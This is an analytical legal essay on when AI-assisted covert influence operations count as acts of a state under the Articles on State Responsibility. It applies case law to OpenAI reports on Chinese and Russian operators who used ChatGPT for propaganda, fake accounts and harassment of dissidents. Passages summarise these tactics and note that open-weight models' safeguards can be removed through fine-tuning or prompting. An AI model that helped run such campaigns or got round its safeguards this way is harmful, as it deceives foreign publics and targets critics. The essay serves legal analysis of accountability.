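# When AI-assisted influence operations legally count as acts of a state

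## What must be shown before a state is responsible

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what people in another country think or do, often through fake accounts. Some governments run these operations with their own staff, some pay companies to run them, and others have sympathisers who act unasked. Under international law, a state is not responsible for everything its citizens or sympathisers do abroad. So a government that wants to hold another state responsible for an operation has to show that the operation was that state's act and that it broke a rule binding on that state.

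Operators now use commercial AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for part of this work, much of it office work. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of users who were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write short English comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, add text to images, write code to automate logins on several platforms, and polish internal reports on how to keep fake accounts alive. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another group, which promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT supplied posts, logos for Telegram channels and summaries in Russian of what the channels were doing. It did not supply the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked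 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The model did some of the drafting in operations run by people, and the legal question is what relationship those people have to a government.

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run on their own machines, where its maker cannot see how it is used. The maker of a commercial model can refuse requests, close accounts and read what users type. This difference matters here mainly because it affects whether the maker has records of the use. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked for help with the wording of a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.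 The user's reports also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and users can get round its safeguards through further training or clever prompting. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, adds that misuse of these models is harder to trace. An official who drafts propaganda on ChatGPT, for example, leaves records with a foreign company that would not exist there if the official used a local copy of Qwen.

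### The two elements

The general rules come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The United Nations General Assembly elects the Commission's legal experts to codify and develop international law. Under the basic test in Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

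Attribution is necessary because a state cannot act by itself. In its commentary of 2001, titled *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries*, the Commission observes that an act of the state must involve some human being or group, and that the question is which people count as acting for it. Breach depends on what the state had promised or was otherwise bound to do. Lawyers call these obligations, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, primary rules. The Articles do not contain them, but set out the general rules about responsibility, which are called secondary rules. A government can therefore use the Articles to determine whether a troll farm's posts count as its neighbour's conduct, but must consult the primary rules to determine whether the posting was unlawful.

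The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It applies the test in the same order. In its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the court said it must first determine how far the acts were legally Iran's, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

Article 2 sets no further general condition. Damage and an intention to harm matter only if the particular obligation requires them. Under Article 3, a state cannot defend a campaign by citing a domestic statute that authorised it, and a campaign that breaks the state's own law does not necessarily break an international rule. A campaign can also breach a platform's terms of service, which are a contract with the user, without breaking an international rule.

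An invented case shows how the elements come apart. Suppose a ministry in state A orders its press staff to run forty fake accounts, with text from a chatbot, that praise A's ski resorts to readers in state B. The staff are officials doing their jobs, so the accounts are A's conduct. But it is hard to name an international obligation that covert advertising for ski resorts would breach. Now suppose instead that a club of A's citizens, with their own money and no word from any official, breaks into B's voter register on election day and deletes it. Had the ministry done this, B would have a strong claim. As things stand, nobody whose conduct counts as A's took part, and the deletion is not A's act. (Strictly, then, A has not breached anything by the deletion. What the case contains is conduct of a kind that would be a breach if it were A's.)

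A state that is not responsible for an operation might still be responsible for its own failure to act. The Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. A claimant has to prove that the state had a duty to act and failed to do so.

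The ski resort example is closer to the usual case than the voter register example. EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour". This is a working definition for analysts, not a ruling on international law, but it comes from officials whose job is to expose such campaigns. It is a good reason not to treat proof that a government was involved as proof that it acted unlawfully. The Commission writes more generally that showing conduct is attributable to a state "says nothing, as such, about the legality" of the conduct.

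### Technical, political and legal attribution

Investigators, foreign ministries and lawyers use the word "attribution" to mean different things. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three senses.

Technical attribution means identifying the accounts, devices, places and people behind an operation. Company attribution, meaning what an AI company or platform publishes about the accounts it removed, is mostly technical. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it did not name a Russian ministry or agency as the operator.

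Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state is responsible. Governments often base it on intelligence and on calculations about allies, timing and their relationship with the accused state. A government may make such a statement without claiming that anyone broke international law.

Legal attribution means treating what a person or group did as the conduct of a state under the rules in the Articles. It relies on technical findings for its facts, but identifying the operator is not enough. The operator's tie to the state must also be shown. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal said in 1987 that a claimant must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State".

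Canada (2022), Germany (2021) and Ireland (2023) all distinguish legal from political attribution in national positions collected on *Attribution*, a page by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). For Germany, the European Union's decision to put a hacker on its cyber sanctions list does not mean that Germany legally attributes the hacker's conduct to a state. Finland (2020) adds that a public accusation can have legal effects to the extent that it includes a determination that a state committed a wrongful act. A single press release can therefore be both political and legal, depending on what it asserts.

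The distinction matters most in practice when the targeted state wants to take countermeasures, which are responses that would be unlawful had the other state not acted unlawfully first. Article 49 permits them only against a state that is responsible for an internationally wrongful act. Responsibility requires both legal attribution and a breach, and neither a technical report nor a political accusation establishes it alone. A government can make the legal attribution itself without a prior court ruling, and Germany calls this "first and foremost a national prerogative". But a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act of its own, in CCDCOE's view even if it assessed the evidence reasonably.

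### How firm the rules are

The Articles, which the Commission adopted in 2001 as *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, bind states only to the extent that they match customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The Articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them in a resolution of December 2001.

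For the attribution rules, Articles 4 to 11, the case that they do match is strong. The ICJ said in 1999 that the rule on state organs, now Article 4, "is of a customary character". Brazil told the United Nations in 2021 that states and international courts have consistently recognised the attribution rules as custom, while Ireland describes the Articles as not legally binding but in most respects widely accepted as reflecting it. There is also a good deal of case law. Chen and colleagues cite a United Nations count of 163 cases between 2001 and January 2016 that referred to the Articles, and later counts added 86, 83 and 88. Those figures cover the Articles as a whole, so they are looser evidence for the attribution rules than they first appear. Perhaps more telling is who is doing the citing. Chen and colleagues are two Chinese and two European lawyers, writing for a project meant partly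 to find out where the two sides diverge, and on the customary status of Articles 4 to 11 they do not. (They write for themselves and not for their governments.)

Chen and colleagues report that it remains contested whether cyberspace has its own attribution rules. Article 55 allows for them, because a special rule of international law displaces the general one where it governs a question of responsibility. Some might want a special rule with a looser test because it would catch more operators who hide behind false identities and borrowed infrastructure, and more states that work through proxies whose ties to them are difficult to document. Brazil, Germany and Ireland all apply the general rules to cyber operations, with a reservation in case special ones exist, but none of them identifies a special rule in the positions that CCDCOE reproduces. Brazil adds that the difficulty of tracing an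 operation must not be used to justify a lower standard for attribution.

The general rules therefore apply unless a state can show enough practice to prove an exception. Even then, the exception might not cover influence campaigns, because a rule that developed around hacking would not obviously extend to people who open accounts and post on them.

Lawyers studying how international law applies to cyber operations often begin with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which nineteen international law experts wrote and published in 2017. CCDCOE organised the drafting, and the American law professor Michael Schmitt directed it. The manual starts from the premise that law older than the internet applies to cyber operations, and it examines attribution at length. It is influential but not binding. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO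 or any state. A third edition is under way, and CCDCOE has invited outside experts to contribute.

### The routes to attribution

By default, international law does not attribute private conduct to the state. The Commission notes that the law could in theory hold a state responsible for the acts of all its nationals, residents and companies, but it does not, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation and partly out of respect for people who act on their own account. Writing in Russian, from Moscow, in praise of the Russian government therefore does not by itself make an operator's conduct an act of the Russian state.

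Articles 4 to 11 list the situations in which conduct counts as the state's. A state is not responsible for conduct outside these situations unless it has given some special undertaking. Five of the eight articles matter for influence operations.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's |
|---|---|
| 4 | State organs: any person or body that is part of the state's structure, at any rank, national or local |
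| 5 | People or bodies outside that structure to whom the state's law gives governmental authority, when they act in that capacity |
| 7 | Anyone under Article 4 or 5 who exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions, but still acts in an official capacity |
| 8 | Private people or groups who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
| 11 | Anyone else, to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own |

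Article 7 prevents a state from avoiding attribution under Articles 4 and 5 by arguing that its officer exceeded their authority, but it is not a separate ground for attribution. States and courts accept the wording of Article 8 but disagree about how much control it requires. The three articles missing from the table cover organs that one state lends to another, people who step in when the official authorities have collapsed, and rebels who go on to form a government or a new state.

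Ireland suggested in 2023 that the routes through direction or control and through adoption are arguably the most relevant online, because cyber operations are so hard to trace to a particular organ or official. That reasoning fits a hacked server better than a case in which the operator has typed the unit's work reports into a foreign company's chatbot. According to OpenAI, the user who wanted a plan against Takaichi had links to Chinese law enforcement. A police force is a clear example of a state organ, so the inquiry for a user like that begins with Article 4.

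## When the user is a government official

Under Article 4(1), the conduct of a state organ at any level is an act of the state, whether the organ legislates, governs, judges or does anything else. Under Article 4(2), organs include any person or body that has that status in the state's own law. Both a police constable and the police force can therefore be organs. Chen and colleagues name the American National Security Agency, Britain's Government Communications Headquarters and military cyber commands as organs that work online.

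The inclusion of local bodies matters because the user in the Takaichi case wrote about the work of teams in one Chinese province. A national government would not escape responsibility by saying that it knew nothing of what a provincial police force was doing, or had no power to stop it. Many legal systems divide the state into ministries and other bodies that people must sue separately, but international law treats the state as one legal person, as the Commission explained in a United Nations draft of its commentary.

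A United Nations compilation of international decisions shows that attribution extends to the acts of local government. The arbitrators in *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004) treated the acts of municipal authorities as attributable to the central government. In *Mondev v. United States* (2002), the American government did not dispute that decisions of the City of Boston counted as its own. Another tribunal quoted the Commission's view that it is irrelevant whether a federal parliament can force a local unit to respect the country's obligations.

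The work also does not have to be typical for the organ. In 2000, Korea argued before a World Trade Organization panel that it was not responsible for an answer from its commerce ministry, because the subject belonged to the transport ministry. The panel rejected this and treated the answer as the whole government's. In *Noble Ventures v. Romania* (2005), Romania argued that an organ's commercial acts should not count as the state's, but the arbitrators saw no reason to exclude them. So if police staff write insults about a Japanese politician as part of their job, that is the state's conduct, even though the work is unusual for a police force.

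### Why no control test is needed

The disagreement over how much control Article 8 requires concerns people outside the state's structure, such as a militia or a hacking group. An officer at work is already part of the state, so a claimant who can show that the operator was an officer doing the unit's work does not have to find the order, name who gave it, or prove that anyone senior knew.

The United Nations Human Rights Committee took this approach in *Sarma v. Sri Lanka* (2003), after an army officer abducted the complainant's son. The Committee considered it irrelevant that the officer had exceeded his authority and that his superiors did not know what he had done. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had similarly reasoned in *Tadić* (1999) that a state's responsibility follows "objectively" from the fact that the wrongdoers were officials.

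Both decisions rest on the rule in Article 7 that an organ's conduct remains the state's even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Without this rule, a government could avoid responsibility by formally forbidding covert campaigns while letting its officers run them. In *Ilaşcu v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights stated the point in stricter terms, holding that under the European Convention on Human Rights a state's authorities are strictly liable for their subordinates and cannot use their inability to control them as an excuse.

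When the user is an official, the argument is about whether they acted in an official capacity. Article 7 sets this limit by requiring that the organ "acts in that capacity". A 1998 draft had those words in Article 4 as well. They now appear only in Article 7, but the limit still applies to organs generally. Read alone, the passage from *Tadić* would make a state answerable for everything an official does, including a fist fight with a foreign neighbour, but the judges were contrasting officials with private fighters and did not need to define the outer limit.

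### The user in the Takaichi case

OpenAI describes the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The request of mid-October 2025 followed public criticism by Sanae Takaichi of the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. She became Japan's first female prime minister later that month. The user wanted help with a plan in six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
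- attacking her position on immigration, with fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents complaining to Japanese politicians
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- turning anger towards American tariffs and away from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

After ChatGPT's refusal, the user stopped for a while. The later status report covered the first five subjects and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags and asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model, and found small numbers of posts online that matched the report. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

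The Takaichi campaign was a small part of the wider activity the user described, which the user called "cyber special operations". One draft report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other updates mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI inferred that there were at least hundreds of operators across China. The user also described thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms.

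The user mentioned over 100 tactics at different times. Some were ordinary trolling, such as flooding critical conversations with irrelevant posts. Others targeted individuals. Operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and filed false reports to get critics' accounts closed. They also forged documents from an American county court and sent them to a platform to try to get content taken down, although a security official quoted by the user said this attempt was never carried through. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the photographs as if somebody else had put the posters up.

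All of this is the user's account, and OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of it. People who report to superiors have a reason to exaggerate, but some of the figures are unflattering, so the user probably didn't invent them. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

### Official capacity

The leading award on capacity is the France and Mexico Mixed Claims Commission's *Jean-Baptiste Caire Case* (1929). Two Mexican army officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. They clearly exceeded their powers, but the commission held Mexico responsible because they had acted under cover of their status and used means that they had only because of that status. The commission would have excused Mexico only if the killing had no connection with the officers'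 official function.

Capacity is thus different from competence, which is what an official has the legal power to do. According to a United Nations record of the International Law Commission's debate on the draft rule, one speaker used *Caire* to illustrate this distinction. The officers had no competence to kill a man for refusing to pay them, but they still acted as officers when they killed him.

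In an older case between Mexico and the United States, a deputy constable in Texas with a grudge against Mallén, a Mexican consul, assaulted him twice. The first assault was a private attack, but the commissioners held the United States responsible for the second, when the constable showed his badge and took Mallén to jail. Although his motive had not changed, he could not have jailed anybody as a private citizen.

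In *Kenneth P. Yeager v. The Islamic Republic of Iran* (1987), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal also attributed one act to the state but not another. Yeager, an American who worked for a helicopter company, was trying to get his family out of Tehran during the revolution. His daughter had a confirmed ticket, but an agent of the state-controlled airline Iran Air demanded another 20,000 rials before letting her on the flight. Six weeks later, two armed men wearing the arm bands of the new government's supporters gave Yeager and his wife half an hour to pack and leave their home. The tribunal attributed the expulsion to Iran, but not the airline agent's demand, because the agent had acted in a purely private capacity. A state is not responsible for such an act even if the official uses means the state provided for the job.

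The airline agent's case is hard to reconcile with *Caire*, because the agent and the officers both used their jobs to get money for themselves. A footnote to the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 7 also gives taking a bribe to perform an official act as an example of unauthorised conduct that the article covers. A wish for private profit therefore cannot be enough to make an act private. One possible distinction is what the office contributed. The Mexican officers used military force and a barracks, while the airline agent held up a passenger and pocketed a fee. But a passenger at that counter could reasonably have thought she was dealing with the airline, and another tribunal might have decided differently.

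The Commission attributes to the state what its organs do when they are "purportedly or apparently carrying out their official functions", but not the private acts of people who happen to be officials. The test, according to the commentary, is whether they acted with apparent authority.

### When the operator hides the office

Apparent authority is an awkward test for a covert campaign. A victim who sees a badge, a uniform or a barracks can reasonably assume that the person in front of them represents the state, and can't be expected to know what that person's superiors have forbidden. But a covert campaign depends on readers not seeing an official, so its fake accounts are made to look like ordinary people, such as a Japanese pensioner or a student in Ohio. If attribution required a visible official, states could avoid responsibility for any operation by concealing their role in it.

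Appearances can even suggest the wrong country. According to the ChatGPT user, Chinese operators once posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. The operators appeared to have American authority, but their warning was clearly not an act of the United States.

On the better reading, the appearance of official action matters only when the official was not really doing the job. The Commission's formula covers conduct that is purportedly *or* apparently official, and it would be odd if it left out conduct that actually was. Practice fits this reading. In 1985, French secret service agents, two of whom had travelled as a Swiss married couple, sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. Once France admitted that its agents had acted on orders, it did not argue that their false identities made the sinking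 private. In *Yeager*, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal also cited an earlier case in which informal Mexican guards were acting for Mexico although they had neither uniforms nor insignia.

A claimant therefore has to show by other means in what capacity the operator really acted. Neither *Caire* nor *Yeager* contains a checklist, but the operator's task, their working hours, the information they used, and their reports to superiors all seem relevant.

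The task is the most important evidence of whether an officer is acting officially. If the unit's job is to run accounts against critics abroad, an officer who runs such accounts is doing that job. Working time is much weaker evidence, because police on shifts may be on duty outside office hours, and office workers post private opinions during them. OpenAI noted that another group of users, probably in China, was mostly active during mainland business hours, but it gave no hours for the user in the Takaichi case.

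Official information can link the writing to the user's office if an outsider could not have had that information. For example, the user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet. If the details are accurate and were not public, they suggest access to police work, although a contractor might have had the same access.

Reports to superiors are good evidence that the writer worked for an organisation, but they don't show which one. The private company whose staff probably ran the data-centre campaign also had ChatGPT polish its internal reports. The Takaichi reports are more telling because they describe work by public security staff, and because OpenAI refers to figures for the user's own "unit".

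### One officer, five situations

Suppose a sergeant works in a provincial police unit that runs fake accounts aimed at foreigners. The sergeant's English is poor, so a chatbot writes the posts.

The easiest case is a campaign that a superior ordered. The posts are then the state's conduct under Article 4, even if the sergeant thinks the campaign is unwise or the country's own constitution forbids it. The claimant does not need the order itself, since showing that the campaign was the unit's work would be enough.

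If the department forbids staff to use foreign chatbots and the sergeant uses one anyway, on a personal account, to finish the unit's posts on time, the sergeant's conduct is still the state's. Article 7 exists for this situation, in which an official breaks an instruction about how to do the job while doing it. Chen and colleagues give the more dramatic example of a military cyber officer who shuts down another country's power grid without authorisation. Their officer uses official infrastructure, while the sergeant pays for the chatbot personally, so a government would have a slightly better argument that the sergeant was acting privately. That argument should fail once the posts turn up in the unit's accounts or reports, because using a personal tool for official work doesn't make the work private.

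If a mining company instead pays the sergeant to spend evenings writing posts against a foreign competitor, the posts are not the state's. Chen and colleagues reach the same result for an official who gets into computer systems to commit crimes exclusively for private gain. The case is harder if the sergeant borrows some of the unit's fake accounts for the evening job. *Yeager* suggests that the answer is the same, because using the state's equipment does not by itself make a private act official. *Caire* gives weight to the use of the state's means, but the officers in that case also used their rank, whereas the sergeant's readers don't know that a police officer is involved. The posts are therefore probably private. The answer would change if the company paid for something that only a police officer could supply, such as an official demand that a platform remove the competitor's page, which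 is much closer to the bribe in the Commission's footnote.

A fourth possibility is that the sergeant goes home, picks up a private phone and attacks the same foreign politician out of conviction. Nobody asked for the posts, and nobody at work hears about them. They are a citizen's opinions, and the state is not responsible for them just because it pays the citizen's salary. They might look exactly like the posts from the office, with the same target, the same phrases and perhaps the same chatbot, so the main way to tell them apart is evidence of whether they were assigned and reported. If the sergeant adds the evening's posts to the unit's weekly total, and the unit has been asking staff for extra posts from home, they are hard to call private. Patriotism does not decide the matter either way, because an officer who believes every word of an assigned post has still written it for the police.

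The last situation replaces the sergeant with a civilian auxiliary who is "associated with" the police. Whether Article 4 applies depends on what the association is. Someone on the force's staff list with a civilian grade is as much a part of the state's structure as the sergeant. Someone outside that structure could still count as an organ if the group they work in depends completely on the state. Chen and colleagues imagine an emergency team of company and government staff over which the state keeps full authority, and suggest that the team could be an organ even without formal status in national law.

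If the auxiliary is neither on the staff nor completely dependent, their work can still be the state's conduct, but the claimant has to prove more, usually under the rule for private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 mentions auxiliaries whom state organs recruit but leave outside the official structure. Similarly, the tribunal in Yeager doubted that the Revolutionary Guards who expelled him were organs in February 1979, since the government had not yet formally recognised them, but attributed their conduct to the state because they were in fact acting for the new government.

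### Company rules and VPNs

OpenAI forbids the use of its models for covert influence operations and banned the user's account, but this does not affect attribution. Whether the user acted in an official capacity depends on their relationship with the state, not their agreement with OpenAI. An officer's conduct remains the state's even when it breaks the state's own law and orders, and a foreign company's rules cannot have more effect than those. Most covert campaigns break some platform's rules, so if breaking them made a campaign private, hardly any would count as official.

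A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so an officer in China may appear to be in California. OpenAI reports no VPN use by the user in the Takaichi case, though it does report it by another group of users, who were probably in China and were looking up information about Americans. A VPN can make the officer harder to find, which is a problem of technical attribution and proof, but it does not change who employs the officer or what the officer was doing. The same is true of a false name, a borrowed phone number or a foreign payment card.

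### What "associated" leaves open

If the user was a member of a provincial police force and the reports were part of the job, drafting the plan and polishing the reports were acts of China under Article 4. Japan would not have to show that anyone in Beijing ordered the campaign or knew of it. ChatGPT's refusal would not change whether the user acted in an official capacity. Whether the campaign was unlawful would be a separate question.

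But OpenAI does not say that the user held a police post. "Associated with" could describe a sworn officer, a civilian clerk, a software supplier's employee who worked in the police building, or a consultant who wrote up other people's work. The reference to the user's "unit" makes the more distant relationships less likely but does not rule them out. In 2023, by contrast, the United States Department of Justice alleged that Chinese police officers themselves had used fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad. If that allegation were proved, the conduct would fall directly under Article 4.

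OpenAI is more definite about the institution than about the user's position. It writes that Chinese law enforcement appears to have launched the campaign against Takaichi. The institution may matter more, because the user asked for a plan and edited a report, while other people may have done the posting. If those people were police staff, their posts were China's conduct even if the user was only a consultant. If the user was a police officer but an outside company did the posting, Article 4 would cover the officer's part and any instructions from the police, but Japan would have to connect the company's posts to the state in another way. The Japanese influencers whom the operation reportedly asked for help have an even weaker link to the state, because a request from a police unit does not make an outsider an organ of the state.

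## When the user is a contractor: instructions and the control tests

The people behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign were probably the social media team of a private company with provincial government clients, rather than officials. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes their work in more detail.

The team wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. It also asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid to be available when demand peaks. The strips were to blame data centres for rising prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the material beside links to genuine news stories. The team also targeted Chinese people living abroad. It asked for insults against the dissident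 Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, which ChatGPT refused to write. It also asked for messages to a YouTuber, written as if by Chinese immigrants in America, that encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign caught on beyond its own accounts.

Under Article 4, an order from a provincial government would be China's own act. But OpenAI publishes no contract or order, and does not say which client, if any, asked for the data-centre posts. The documents the team uploaded were its own. One report set out its objectives and its strategies for influencing public opinion. Another, on Facebook, recommended invented people with believable daily lives, paid advertisements alongside ordinary posts, and backup accounts in case the platform closed some. A company with government clients can also work for other people,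 or run a campaign to show future clients what it can do. A claimant therefore has to show that this campaign was China's act, not just that the company works for provincial governments. The rules on attribution offer several ways to do so.

The other campaign in the same publication, "Tech and Tariffs", offers a claimant less evidence. Its operators used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for, so there is no identified employer or client whose relationship with the operators could be tested.

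### Public power in private hands

Article 5 covers outsiders who exercise "elements of the governmental authority". Chen and colleagues set out three conditions that a claimant has to meet under it. The state must have conferred public authority on the company, the conduct must be an exercise of that authority, and the company must have been acting in its official role at the time. The claimant does not also have to show that any official controlled the company, which may have had complete discretion over how to do the work.

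The International Law Commission had in mind businesses such as security firms that guard prisons and can detain and discipline inmates, and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. As online examples, Chen and colleagues suggest firms that a government hires for national cyber defence and internet providers that the law requires to carry out surveillance.

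It is doubtful that running propaganda accounts belongs on this list. The Commission did not define governmental authority, but it wrote that beyond a certain limit, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It also wrote that the content and purpose of the powers matter, along with how the state confers them and how accountable the company is to the government. This reasoning could help a claim against China. OpenAI describes a commercial ecosystem that supports the Party-state's priorities in "public opinion guidance". If a government regards guiding opinion as one of its tasks, a company paid to do it is arguably doing government work.

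But the company used no power that private people lack. Anybody can open an account on X under a false name and complain about electricity bills. A prison guard can lawfully lock people up only because the state has given the guard that power. Serving a government's purposes is not enough, or a printer who produced a ministry's leaflets would be exercising governmental authority too. The answer would be different for a company with legal power to order platforms to delete posts or hand over users' data.

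The requirement that the state's law confer the authority is also hard to meet. Chen and colleagues accept that a contract can confer it, but the Commission wanted the law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, and called the category narrow. An ordinary service contract only makes the company a supplier. The international lawyer Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out in *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) that any such authority may be in a classified contract or procurement agreement, which the claimant may never see. Article 5 is therefore a poor fit for most troll farms, even those that work only for the government.

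### Three words in Article 8

Article 8, on instructions, direction and control, is the usual rule for contractors. The work does not have to be governmental, so the rule can cover posting comments as well as guarding a prison. According to the Commission, any one of the three is enough, provided it relates to the conduct the claimant complains about.

Lawyers often merge instructions, direction and control. James Crawford, the Commission's special rapporteur when it completed the Articles, treated direction and control as a single standard. Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in *Tadić*, paired instructions with direction instead. The international lawyer Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) that all three are separate tests, based on how the article was drafted. In 1974 Roberto Ago, an earlier special rapporteur,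 proposed to attribute the conduct of people "in fact acting on behalf of" a state. Crawford replaced this in 1998 with people acting on its instructions or under its "direction and control". The drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that claimants would not have to prove both.

This is good evidence that the Commission meant direction and control to be alternatives, but weaker evidence of how they differ, because the commentary discusses them together and defines neither.

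### What a contract has to contain

Instructions are the most promising basis for attributing a contractor's acts to a state. The state decides to do something and tells someone outside its structure to do it. Chen and colleagues count requests as well as orders as instructions. Mačák's test is stricter on paper because it requires the private party to be subordinate to the state at that moment, but he accepts that taking the instructions and acting on them can be enough to show subordination. A company that signs a contract, delivers the posts and sends an invoice would satisfy either test.

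The instructions must concern the particular operation. The ICJ applied a similar idea in the Tehran embassy case. Before the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on young Iranians to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel with all their might, but the court did not read this as authorization to invade the embassy.

But a state does not have to specify every detail. In Mačák's view, a state that deliberately keeps its instructions vague takes the risk that the contractor will interpret them in a way that makes the state responsible. Even broadly worded instructions must still show that the state was willing to authorise the unlawful conduct.

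Suppose a Chinese provincial office signs a contract with a company to "promote the province's image overseas". The contract doesn't specify an influence operation, since the company could fulfil it by buying advertisements in travel magazines. Now suppose the office orders 500 English comments a month that blame data centres for high electricity bills, posted from accounts presented as American. This order specifies the audience, the message and the method, so the resulting posts are China's conduct, even if the company chooses the account names and the wording of the comments.

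The form of the order does not matter much. A message from an official to the company's project manager would be as valid as a signed contract because, as Mačák notes, the relationship between the state and the company needs no basis in domestic law. But the claimant has to show that the order came from somebody acting for the state, that the company was acting on it when it posted, and that it covered the conduct that made the campaign unlawful.

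According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take the risk that the outsiders will carry them out unlawfully. Its responsibility depends on whether the unlawful part was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. If a ministry orders anonymous comments that look like the views of local people, fake accounts are plainly part of the job. If it orders "online publicity" and the company forges a court document, the claimant will find it much harder to attribute the forgery to the state. Mačák gives the example of a state that hires a company to check the state's networks for weaknesses. If the company's employees use their access to attack another country, the attack is not an act of the state that hired the company.

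An order also covers only the campaign it describes. If a province ordered the comments on electricity prices, that order alone would not make the attempts to insult Li Ying an act of China, because they had a different target and audience. A claimant would need a second order, or one broad enough to cover both. It is also not enough that the police-linked user in the Takaichi case had targeted Li earlier. Two groups can attack the same dissident because they share a client, or because both saw the same news coverage.

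The company's strategy report, which the team uploaded, would become a state's instruction if an official read it and told the company to go ahead, but OpenAI reports no such approval. The operation's subject, American electricity prices, is an odd concern for a provincial government, so the idea might have come from higher up or from the company itself.

### Direction

Mačák calls direction possibly the least studied of the three links. He takes it to mean ongoing guidance of the state's subordinates, without an express order for each act. Crawford suggested in a footnote that within such a relationship even a hint might make the state responsible. Mačák doubts that states would accept this, since open encouragement is not enough under current law.

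To prove the subordination, Mačák would look for threats or inducements. He relies on a 2005 decision of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which expected to find one or the other in most cases where a government directs a private body. That dispute was about subsidies for computer chips, so it is only an analogy. Payment is an obvious inducement, but it can't be sufficient alone, or the direction test would cover all the state-funded groups that the ICJ has excluded under the control test. The official must also be guiding the work. An official who meets the team every Monday, praises some themes, drops others and expects the next batch to reflect those choices would be directing the campaign even without writing an order.

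In its February 2026 publication, OpenAI describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist. The user sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from someone described as a manager, including edits to the articles and detailed feedback. OpenAI does not identify the manager. The instructions would be strong evidence of state direction if the manager was a Russian official, but would only show how a private agency treated its writers if the manager ran one.

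### Nicaragua and the contras

Most of the argument about Article 8 concerns control. It starts with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called *Nicaragua*. The United States was supporting the contras, armed rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua asked the court to treat everything the contras did, including their abuses of civilians, as American conduct.

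The court considered whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and were so much under its control, that they were equivalent to an American organ. It found that American help had been crucial to them but that the evidence did not prove "complete dependence". It also found no clear evidence that the United States had actually exercised enough control "in all fields" of their activity. The United States could have threatened to cut off the money, but having a means of control is different from using it. The same distinction applies to a government that could cancel a troll farm's contract but never tells it what to post.

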